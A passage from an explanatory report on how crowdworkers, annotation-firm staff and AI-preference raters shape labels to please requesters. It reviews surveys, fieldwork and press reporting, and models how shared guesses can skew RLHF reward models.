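Other workers took the task but did a little more than it required. One told McInnis and colleagues about using a character counter to write 50 characters over the minimum. That worker was trying to satisfy the requester, but the extra characters don't show whether the opinion in the text was sincere.

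### Wanting to know what a task is for

The most detailed figures come from Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. They paid US workers $2.50 each to complete a survey about annotation tasks. To include workers whom most requesters exclude, they accepted anyone with at least 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate. They received 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. That leaves 148, but most of the percentages they report fit a total of 152.

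Some careless answers may remain in the data. About 70% of respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the platform's median wage. That claim would be more plausible if many of them were like Kauffman, who turned to MTurk because illness forced her to work from home.

Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped when they were unsure of the best answer. The most popular choice, selected by 69.1%, was knowing the purpose of the question. Half wanted more context, and 34.9% wanted to know which platform would use the annotations. Workers often said they found sentiment and other subjective ratings confusing.

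A worker might want to know a task's purpose in order to guess which answer the requester will accept, but a conscientious worker would want to know it too. Someone marking rude comments, for example, should probably be stricter if the labels will protect children on a games site than if they will help linguists study slang. The survey can't separate these motives because its only options besides "other" were context, purpose and platform. It had no specific option for workers who wanted to know which answer would get them paid.

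The answers about time limits are easier to interpret. Some requesters reject work that a person finishes too quickly, and 22.4% of respondents said this had happened to them unfairly. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% said they spent the extra time on other things. The share is probably higher among people who had worked under such a rule, because the total seems to include people who hadn't. Huang and colleagues quote a Reddit user describing how they finished a survey that threatened to reject fast workers: "made some lunch, checked my text messages then submitted".

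Padding the time shows that many workers will satisfy a check without doing what it is meant to encourage, but not that they would change an opinion for the same reason, since they can wait ten minutes without lying.

Huang and colleagues asked workers about tasks that came with a threat to reject outlying responses, such as those in the top and bottom 5%. The answer options covered how workers spent their time and did not include giving a more typical answer. The researchers did not report the results for this question.

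On another question, though, about a fifth of respondents (20.4%) said that offensive content would cause them to answer untruthfully (the survey's example was a task identifying harmful language). Asked more generally what would lead them to answer untruthfully, 79.6% chose questions that felt like a violation of privacy and 17.1% chose a fear that their answers would be used against them. Those were the only reasons offered besides "other", so the survey can't show how many workers were trying to please the requester.

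### Following rules and filling gaps

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine US MTurk workers, who shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled tweets for hate speech against women. All nine used MTurk mainly for the money, and most put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views.

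One woman said she didn't always agree with a requester's definition of hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". She added that workers who ignored the instructions could have their work rejected or get no more work from that requester. A man in his twenties or so called being subjective "a big no-no for me on MTurk" because, he said, many requesters refuse to pay for batches on subjective grounds.

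Much of this is simply following instructions rather than trying to please the requester. Another interviewee said he would follow a definition if he had one, but if the instructions said only to annotate hate speech, he would use his own judgment about what it was.

A fourth worker relied on past tasks, which she said had "conditioned" her to assume that true hate speech should involve a call to violence, or at least be more than politically incorrect. The new requester might have wanted a much broader definition. Even a requester who wrote neutral instructions could therefore receive labels shaped by earlier requesters' preferences. She also said that she would normally ask for more guidelines when the instructions were so thin, which suggests that at least some workers guess because they can't get an answer.

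Two workers sometimes held to their own views. One, a man in his sixties, said he used his experience in the work and assumed requesters were partly paying for it. He thought his long record on the platform gave him "a bit of power in the system". This fits the earlier model's prediction that workers with less to lose from a rejection will report their own views more often, though he is only one person. The other, the woman who followed rules she disagreed with, said she sometimes put her values first, even though it got her into trouble.

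None of the interviews shows how many labels changed. Hettiachchi and colleagues did not collect the private opinion of the woman who followed the rules alongside each of her labels, so she might have disagreed with the rules on one tweet in a hundred or on half the tweets. People who agree to a 45-minute video call with a researcher may also be more conscientious than most crowdworkers.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also gave 109 other workers a labelling task and personality questionnaires. Workers who placed more value on acting according to their principles agreed less with the experts' labels (a correlation of −0.55 in the second half of the task). The researchers argue that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values. A simpler explanation may be that these workers also labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.61). The experts had judged 90 of the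 140 tweets not to be hateful, so workers who applied the label more freely would tend to disagree with them, whether or not the others were suppressing their values.

### Publishing the rejected answers

One team tried to reduce the guessing by showing workers what it had rejected. For *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image*, Melenhorst, Menendez Blanco and Larson (2014) asked MTurk workers to imagine choosing stock for a small fashion shop. Each worker looked at three pictures of, for example, blouses, decided whether they were similar, and explained why in two or three sentences.

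The researchers wanted a wide range of answers. But they noted that workers were used to requesters who wanted one correct answer, and often worried that their answers to an open question would be rejected. The researchers therefore added a "Reject List" to the task, which started empty and grew as they rejected answers. It eventually held six answers, including one they had accepted but considered borderline.

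The researchers rejected only answers that gave no information about how the blouses resembled or differed. One answer said the three looked different, and another praised everything as fabulous. A worker reading the list could learn what counted as an answer without learning which opinion of the blouses the researchers preferred. Examples of good answers would have been riskier, since the earlier experiments with "how long" questions suggest that people copy examples.

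Melenhorst and colleagues considered the list a success, partly because no worker objected to it, but they never ran the task without it and had no tangible evidence that it improved the answers. They still rejected 92 of 1,313 submissions, or 7%, which is more than 20 times the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. The platforms and tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the workers' nervousness about an open question seems reasonable.

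The same method would be harder to use for preference labels. A requester could list explanations that were empty or about the wrong reply. But if the list included a reasoned preference for the warmer reply to the short story, workers would learn to choose the cooler one.

### What workers may leave out

Sehgal and colleagues' study also gives some idea of how far workers' accounts can differ from their behaviour. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hid their individual answers. This method put the figure at 14.2%, so embarrassment does not seem to have affected the direct answers much.

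The chat histories of the 408 workers mentioned earlier, all weekly ChatGPT users, showed that 68.4% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of survey respondents also used ChatGPT weekly. If they used it on studies at the same rate, at least 43% of all respondents had used AI on a study, about three times as many as the survey suggested.

The two groups may have differed in other ways, and many workers may have forgotten. Most of the 408 had used ChatGPT on fewer than 2% of their submissions. But opening a chatbot is more memorable than picking the cooler of two replies because the requester would probably like it. Workers who occasionally choose replies this way may not remember it when surveyed, and some may never have noticed doing it.

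## Fieldwork and reporting from annotation firms

Annotation firms hold meetings to discuss what a requester wants, whereas crowdworkers usually guess on their own. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. It also draws on 24 interviews, including some with managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

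Both firms hire people other employers tend to overlook. The Buenos Aires office employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them Argentina's minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm had three salaried staff and paid about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, by the picture.

### A petrol station without instructions

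In one project, a large local company gave the Buenos Aires firm video of a petrol station and asked it to count and classify the vehicles. The company had given the same job to several annotation firms and planned to sign a contract with the one that did best. Unusually, it let the firms choose the categories.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked out how to classify the vehicles in a 60-minute video. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and several worried about not knowing what the client expected. The quality analyst, whom the researchers call Nati, said of the team's decisions, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

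Miceli and colleagues conclude that the team came to ask mainly what the client would want, instead of what the footage contained. But those questions are hard to separate here, because whether an SUV counts as a car depends on what the client will use the count for. Nobody in the account gives up a category they thought was better, so the project is not a clear case of requester-pleasing. It does show how readily staff think about the client when they have no instructions, though this team was also competing for a contract, which gave it more reason than usual to guess what the client wanted.

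*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes what seems to be the same project and adds that the client wanted the labels in "neutral Spanish", without local idioms. The mostly Argentine staff therefore debated which words for vehicles the client would consider neutral, and an annotator's everyday word could be the wrong answer.

Elisabeth, a reviewer at the firm, recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She decided she had "been wrong all along". After that, she could give the client's answer without hiding a different opinion, like the rater in the earlier example who comes to trust the pharmacists about aspirin.

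### How firms define quality

Miceli and colleagues asked people at both firms, and the managers elsewhere, what quality meant. Nearly all said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects. An engineer at the Berlin company saw it the same way as a buyer, telling the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

A firm has good reasons to think like this. On one project in Sofia, annotators outlined the damage on photographed cars and graded its severity. If half had outlined scratches tightly and half loosely, the client would have struggled to use the results. Eva, the firm's founder, said problems came less from laziness than from people interpreting the same thing differently. When the labels were inconsistent, the project's manager called annotators into the office and worked with them for a few hours.

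A chain of reviewers enforces the client's interpretation. Annotators label the data, reviewers confirm or correct the labels, and quality analysts check the result. Some firms add team leaders and project managers. Questions go up the same chain. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer who couldn't answer an annotator's question asked the team leader, who could ask the quality analysts, who could ask the client. The client had the final say. At both firms, people with doubts were more likely to ask a superior than to settle the matter among themselves.

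*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes a similar structure at Indian firms. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who manage annotation and 12 AI practitioners who use the labels. Most of the annotators marked up images for self-driving cars. A quality checker reviewed everything that four or five annotators produced, a senior checker reviewed a random sample, and a project manager made a final check. By then, accuracy was usually about 98%.

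A figure like that can arise without any annotator trying to please the client. Suppose annotators label everything as they see it and differ from the client on 10% of objects. If the checkers catch four in five of those differences and have them changed, 2% remain and the accuracy is 98%. The finished labels match the client's view because of the checkers. Requester-pleasing begins when annotators expect a correction and choose the client's label from the start.

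There may also have been little disagreement to suppress. Miceli and colleagues found that the client's labels matched the annotators' own perceptions in most cases. In another project in Sofia, the client asked for the sex, age group and ethnicity of people in photographs, with "Latino" and "Korean" among the ethnic categories. A researcher said she would have had trouble telling whether someone was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes and insisted that everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him about it.

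Miceli and colleagues see this as a sign of the client's power, which people had accepted so completely that the categories seemed natural. But the annotators might have chosen similar categories anyway. The interviews can't settle this, partly because many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English and gave simplified answers.

### Warnings and corrections

In their later study, Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from the Buenos Aires firm, three online platforms used by Venezuelans, and several managers and requesters. This study shares some fieldwork and interviewees with the 2020 study, so the two are not independent evidence.

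The written threats came from the platforms. One document told workers that the requester valued their "individual opinion", but ended by warning that anyone who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". A worker with an unusual opinion would have to guess whether it counted as low quality. The Buenos Aires firm gave no such written warnings, but its staff felt pressure when reviewers checked their labels and managers evaluated their performance. Managers also encouraged them to think about what the client might want.

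A ban could be disastrous for the Venezuelan workers, who earned about $20 a week on average when the country's minimum wage was around $1 a month. One had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income. In the earlier model of a rater who expects review, she would have a very large L, the value of the future work that a rejection puts at risk.

One of the platform workers, Gonzalo, comes closest to describing requester-pleasing. He labelled posts as hateful or not, and said the examples in the instructions were much simpler than the posts he had to judge. He thought the requesters would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and he expected them to mark him wrong if he disagreed. His own judgment conflicted with the one he expected from the requesters, but he did not say which label he gave such posts or how often he saw them.

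Annotators in India lost time when they made mistakes, because checkers returned faulty work the next morning and the corrections did not count toward that day's target. One annotator's daily target had risen from 30 images to 65. Meeting it in eight hours allows about seven and a half minutes per image, so correcting five returned images would add roughly 37 minutes if each took as long as a new one. None of the annotators Wang and colleagues asked received pay for extra hours.

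Annotators could follow the instructions and still have their work rejected. One team labelled the grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. An annotator on the team argued that the difference sometimes didn't matter, for instance where a fence would keep the car away from both. Others dismissed his objection as laziness. Someone treated this way might reasonably start looking for the client's unwritten rules, and might also stop offering opinions.

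### Rating chatbot replies for Google

Labelling grass involves less personal taste than judging a chatbot's reply, and most of the workers described so far were much poorer than the typical American rater. But insecure work also exists outside poor countries. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Posada's more recent argument that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

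In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation into people who rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal quotes, reposted the article in full (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", many of whom had been teachers or writers or had advanced degrees.

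One rater described a task similar to the one with the short story. She read a prompt and two replies, chose the reply that best fitted the guidelines, and rated any violations. She said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. She also said raters usually received as little information as possible, and said of her work, "We had no idea where it was going."

Raters who don't know the purpose of a task have to rely more on the guidelines and their reviewers' feedback. If the guidelines keep changing, some raters will keep applying the old ones. Rachael Sawyer, another rater, said that replies repeating a user's racial slur used to break the rules but later became acceptable. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed. A rater who accepts such a reply under the new guidelines is following an instruction, whatever they think of it, but one who remembers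 the old rule may reject the reply because they think Google still wants them to.

In December 2024, according to Bansal's article, Google stopped letting contractors working on its Gemini chatbot skip prompts outside their expertise, which removed one way to avoid guessing. They now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater had recently received questions about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he knew nothing about. He still had to submit a rating, even if he had no judgment of his own to suppress.

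Google told the Guardian that the ratings were one of many combined measures of how well its systems worked, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these ratings differ from the preference labels that developers use to train a reward model, but they could still matter indirectly. If raters wrongly believe that Google likes cool replies, a cooler version of the chatbot will score better in tests, and engineers who see those scores may be more likely to keep it. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic assigns workers to support Google engineers on projects that include Gemini.

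### Consensus meetings

After a GlobalLogic rater submitted a rating, other raters judged the same case. If the raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting. The rater who had complained about the guidelines said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

A meeting can improve labels if one rater noticed something the other missed. Suppose two raters judge whether a reply contains a factual error, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and they disagree in the remaining 32%. If discussion leads them to the right answer in three quarters of their disagreements, the final labels are right 88% of the time (64% + 24%).

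If the more forceful rater always wins, and forceful people are no more accurate than others, the final labels are right only 80% of the time (64% where both raters were right, plus 16% where only the forceful one was). The client pays for two raters and a meeting but gets the accuracy of one rater. The record shows complete agreement whether the raters had a useful discussion or one bullied the other, so the client can't tell which happened.

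Casilli told the Guardian that joint decisions can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the group. The rater's account comes from one person and does not show how often anyone gave in. Recording each person's answer before and after the meeting would help show this.

### Unclear standards and sudden dismissals

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found that only 14% considered the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. These answers add up to 100%, so workers who found the standards mostly clear probably had to choose "somewhat unclear", but more than a third still chose the strongest complaint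 available.

In the earlier model, vagueness alone gives raters no reason to misreport; they also need some idea of which answer is safer. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, described how workers might get that idea. The worker said the projects were subjective, although the people running them liked to call them objective. A reviewer without a business background had marked down the worker's answer on a business topic, despite the worker's expertise. Managers preferred people to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. Workers in that position can learn from their marks what reviewers like without hearing the reasons.

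A GlobalLogic worker reported a 97% accuracy target, although the guidance didn't cover the range of replies that raters had to judge. If 10 of every 100 ratings depend on taste, and a rater's taste matches the reviewer's 70% of the time, the rater will lose about three points, which is all that the target allows, even with no factual mistakes. Predicting the reviewer's taste instead of following their own would leave the rater some room for error.

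In the survey, 31% of these workers said they had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The union's report doesn't give the number who lost work because a reviewer disagreed with their judgment. Firms may also suspend people for working too slowly or because an automated system has wrongly flagged their account.

OpenAI's contractors seem to lose work mostly for using AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation or very fast work. One document tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could then hide their AI use more easily. According to one contractor, using AI is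 "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly.

If that is right, a contractor may face little risk for preferring the warmer of two replies, but more for naturally writing with a lot of dashes. Someone who writes that way might change their written comments to satisfy a reviewer without changing which reply they choose. But when reviewers don't explain their suspicions, contractors have to guess at the standard.

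Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one, much like the students who enjoyed "beating the researcher". The contractor described this as a continuing habit, which suggests that checks can miss even deliberate sabotage. Honest but unfashionable preferences should be even harder to detect.

Raters can also lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their labels. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay, according to AFP. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some workers heard their project was winding down, while others blamed their complaints. Raters who have seen colleagues dismissed may become more cautious in general, including in their ratings, but neither report offers evidence of this.

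### Deferring, yielding and hurrying

These accounts mix several kinds of pressure that can produce the same label. For example, a rater might prefer the warmer reply to a short story but submit the cooler one. This is requester-pleasing if the rater deferred to what they think the client likes, but not if they gave in to a colleague who argued for the cooler reply or ran out of time and picked the shorter one.

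Deference to the client tends to push everyone's labels in the same direction. When raters change labels in meetings, the changes depend on who wins the arguments, so they may largely cancel out unless the forceful raters have similar preferences. Hurried raters will make more random mistakes and probably favour replies that are easy to judge quickly.

Hurrying may be the most common of the three. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

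A firm may hurry its raters to please the client. Wang and colleagues found that some Indian firms skipped pre-project training to impress clients with their speed. A worker in the union's report recalled a manager warning that people would lose their jobs unless they worked faster, because the firm had not yet won the project. In such cases the firm pleases the client by giving raters less time to form a judgment, which is different from a rater choosing an answer the client will like.

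The pressures can also combine. In a consensus meeting, two raters may settle a disagreement on the grounds that "the client wants it cooler," especially if both need to get back to work.

### Who tells these stories

The union circulated its survey through social media and worker networks, and wrote the report to persuade policymakers. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond. Bansal spoke to ten people from a workforce that once included almost 2,000 super raters. All ten were disillusioned, but contented raters have less reason to talk to a newspaper.

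The fieldwork may be biased the other way. Miceli and colleagues studied firms that let them in, and the founder of the Sofia firm proposed the annotators they interviewed there. Annotators proposed by their boss might be reluctant to say they disagreed with clients. But the researchers selected firms that hire vulnerable workers partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there. Wang and colleagues worked for Google, and a recruitment agency found their annotators.

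Despite these differences, all the accounts describe workers who answer to standards set by someone above them, so the pressure is very likely real and widespread. But the accounts don't include measurements of how many labels it changed, and nobody compared workers' private judgments with the labels they submitted.

The firms' own records might not help much either. The Buenos Aires firm documents the changes that clients make to instructions so that, if a client complains, it can prove it did as the client asked. But Miceli and colleagues found that firms kept few records of who decided on a label or why. An annotator who silently replaced "van" with the word the client would probably prefer would leave no record of the change.

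## Preference labels for training AI models

Researchers at OpenAI noticed early in their work on RLHF that raters did not judge text as the researchers would. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelance raters chose the best of several options and matched a researcher's choice 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 44% on a sentiment task. These rates are better than they look, because chance agreement among several options is well below 50%. Scale, the company that supplied the raters, estimated each rater's reliability by mixing items the researchers had already answered into the ordinary work. But the researchers had not settled on a standard either, and agreed with each other only 60% of the time, according to *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023).

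### How laboratories chose and corrected raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to bring raters' judgments closer to their own. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. They gave the raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking whether the raters agreed with them. By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

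A high agreement rate between raters and researchers can mean that the raters share the researchers' judgment or that they have learned to predict it. Prediction could even produce the higher rate. If every comparison split the researchers 84% to 16%, two researchers would agree 73% of the time, but a rater who always gave the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen researcher 84% of the time. The raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). That difference is too small to show that the raters were predicting the researchers' answers.

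OpenAI extended this approach to a much wider range of requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reports that one criterion was agreeing with the researchers at least 75% of the time, although OpenAI did not apply this cutoff rigidly. Coyne also quotes the team's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

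The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without giving them the test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening the contractors evidently did not make their judgments identical. The figures don't show how often either group was trying to work out what OpenAI wanted.

On this project, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A contractor who had correctly guessed these priorities and applied them to the training data would have given OpenAI labels it had not asked for.

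One guess could also affect many comparisons. Contractors ranked between 4 and 9 replies at a time, and the reward model learned from every pair. Ranking 4 replies produces 6 pairs, and ranking 9 produces 36. If 5 of 9 replies were warm and 4 were cool, a contractor who moved all the warm replies below the cool ones could change the result of up to 20 pairs.

Anthropic gave its raters much less direction. Coyne quotes a 2022 paper in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues said they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few for very poor work but did not filter by agreement. They hoped a wide range of opinions would be worth about as much as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

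Giving annotators few instructions removes some hints about what the requester wants, but it doesn't stop them from looking for others. The crowdworker whose past tasks had "conditioned" her idea of hate speech also had little instruction. Bai and colleagues also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks it made the workers' judgments less independent, though the project may have needed it.

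These papers are all several years old. Cox's 2026 reporting on OpenAI's contractors is more recent, and the guide that calls for "appropriately warm" replies suggests that OpenAI still wants raters to apply its standard, at least to tone.

### Whose standard a label should record

Coyne argues that developers seldom say what they want raters' judgments for. Raters might extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They might instead provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or a representative group of raters might have some authority to decide how the model should behave.

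If labels should extend the developer's judgment, annotators do good work when they infer what the developer wants. This is no more dishonest than a newspaper subeditor applying the house style. Users also benefit when a chatbot's manner doesn't depend on which contractors rated it. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, and that keeping decisions with the developer makes clear who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm. Annotation firms already work on this basis, and most define quality as meeting the client's expectations.

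The best argument for recording raters' own preferences is that raters may know things the developer doesn't. A rater may know that a joke would offend people in their town, or that a recommended dose is dangerous. If a nurse approves a reply with the wrong dose because the developer seems to like its tone, the developer doesn't get the medical knowledge it paid for.

A company might select and correct raters until they agree with its staff, then tell the public that human preferences shaped its chatbot. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make a company seem to have shared responsibility that it kept.

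Coyne proposes asking about different qualities separately. The developer can decide whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge should judge medical facts, a cross-section of the community should judge what is offensive, and a representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes sides in political controversies. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit a task in which the rater picks the better of two replies. In the short-story example, the rater had only one label to cover both the reply's cool tone, which is a matter of house style, and whether the ending deserved praise, which isn't.

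A wrong guess about what the client wants produces a bad label, whether the label is meant to record the rater's preference or the client's. Suppose the rater prefers the warmer reply but chooses the cooler one to please the client, who would have preferred the warmer one because the praise was earned. The label then records neither preference. Even a client who wants its own standard applied should want raters to guess only if their guesses match its preferences more often than their honest choices do. If honest choices match 70% of the time and guesses match 60%, guessing makes the labels worse for both purposes.

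The client may also want to know what raters themselves think. Coyne points out that a developer may want to follow the community's judgment. A rater who tries to please that developer by imitating its staff will disappoint it.

Vague instructions leave raters to work out what kind of judgment to give. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a contractor could read this as asking for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. The resulting labels would mix all three, which may partly explain why raters often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne has no data on how the contractors read the instruction.

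### What a shared guess does to a reward model

The formula introduced earlier for predicting which reply a rater will choose is called the Bradley–Terry model. With σ(x) standing for 1 / (1 + e^−x), it gives the chance of choosing A as σ(r_A − r_B). A simple way to include requester-pleasing is to add a term, d, for a push toward A that all raters feel because they think the client prefers it:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B + d).

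As an invented example, suppose A is the cool reply to the short story, B is the warm one, and raters actually prefer the warm reply slightly, so that r_A − r_B = −0.4. Without any push, 40% of raters choose the cool reply. A shared push of +0.8 raises that to 60%.

A client might hope to solve the problem by asking more people and taking the majority's answer:

| Number of raters | Majority picks the cool reply, no push | Majority picks the cool reply, shared push |
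|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Adding raters makes the majority more reliable when they answer honestly. When they share a guess, it makes the wrong answer more certain.

Guesses that differ between raters distort the majority label much less than shared guesses do. If half the raters feel a push of 0.8 toward the cool reply and the other half an equal push toward the warm one, about 42% of all raters choose the cool reply. A majority of 101 raters would still pick the warm reply about 96% of the time.

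The client can't detect the shared push from the labels, because they depend only on the sum of the two terms. A true difference of −0.4 with a push of +0.8 produces the same labels as a true difference of +0.4 with no push. In both cases, 60% of the labels favor the cool reply, however many the client buys.

A reward model will also apply the raters' mistake to new replies. Suppose the raters' honest judgments would add 0.4 to a reply's reward for each unit of warmth, but their guess about what the client wants subtracts 0.8. A model fitted to their labels will then learn a reward of −0.4 per unit of warmth. It will mark down warmth even in a reply to someone whose dog has just died, though such a reply may be very different from the ones the client was worried about.

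A push of 0.8 is large but plausible. The random variation in a Bradley–Terry comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so 0.8 is about 0.44 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis of experiments that told participants the hypothesis, the average shift was 0.21 standard deviations, which would be a push of about 0.38. That would erase the preference for the warm reply, leaving an almost exactly even split. The effects in that meta-analysis varied enough that about one in four would be larger than 0.44 standard deviations. The conversion is rough, because most of those participants were not comparing two pieces of text.

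The example also depends on honest raters being closely divided between the replies. If they strongly preferred the warm reply, with a difference of −2, a push of 0.8 would raise the share choosing the cool one from 12% to only 23%. In the original example, the cool reply wins a majority only if the client's wishes influence more than half of all raters.

But small errors in the reward model can grow when developers use it to train the chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the mathematics for an idealised case. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the strength of that penalty is λ, an error of Δr in the difference between two rewards multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by

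e^(Δr/λ).

In the example, Δr is 0.8. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply and λ is 0.5. Training on honest labels would make it give the cool reply 31% of the time, while training on the pushed labels would raise that to 69%. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.2), the figures are 12% and 88%, so a fairly close split among raters, 40% against 60%, has become a consistent habit in the chatbot. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real chatbots choose among far more than two replies and training rarely reaches the ideal result.

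### Experiments that changed how people compared options

Labels alone cannot reveal d, so measuring it requires an experiment that changes what raters think the client wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to such an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, although their participants judged routes on a map.

Participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person might judge a route by the points earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. These criteria can conflict, for instance when a driver picks up a coin but heads away from the destination.

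In one experiment, 39 people saw the points each route earned, 43 saw a measure of how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones, and 42 saw neither. Although the researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, people's choices moved toward whichever measure they saw (p < 0.01 for both).

On Grice's account of conversation, a participant would assume the researchers had included the number for a reason, and might use it to give them what they wanted. But the number also saved people a difficult calculation, so even someone with no interest in pleasing the researchers would have found it useful. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

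Changing only the question had a smaller effect. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another said which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third said which reflected better decision-making. Asking about outcomes moved choices toward the path that earned more points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, though each group had only nine people.

In a later version, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping people would consider how many points they could expect from each route. The only significant shift was toward judging the quality of the decisions. Requesters can evidently influence raters in a direction they didn't predict.

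These results don't show requester-pleasing, because the researchers varied the information or the question but never which answer they seemed to want. Participants who judged immediate outcomes when asked about them were following an instruction. The researchers had also taught everyone what each event was worth, so participants had little personal taste to suppress.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system. Some override their own judgment to teach it norms they approve of. A rater might find a rude reply funny but mark it down because they think chatbots should be polite. The label would then differ from the rater's taste even if the rater had never thought about the client.

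Coyne writes that experiments are still needed on questions such as how instructions affect the way annotators approach their work. Neither the route experiments nor the research on training AI, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it, had raters compare the same chatbot replies while only the client's apparent wishes changed, so they provide no estimate of d for preference labels.

### Raters who contradict themselves

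The Bradley–Terry calculation assumed that raters have an honest preference that the push distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two existing datasets for people who had given inconsistent scores to nearly identical items. PRISM contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15.

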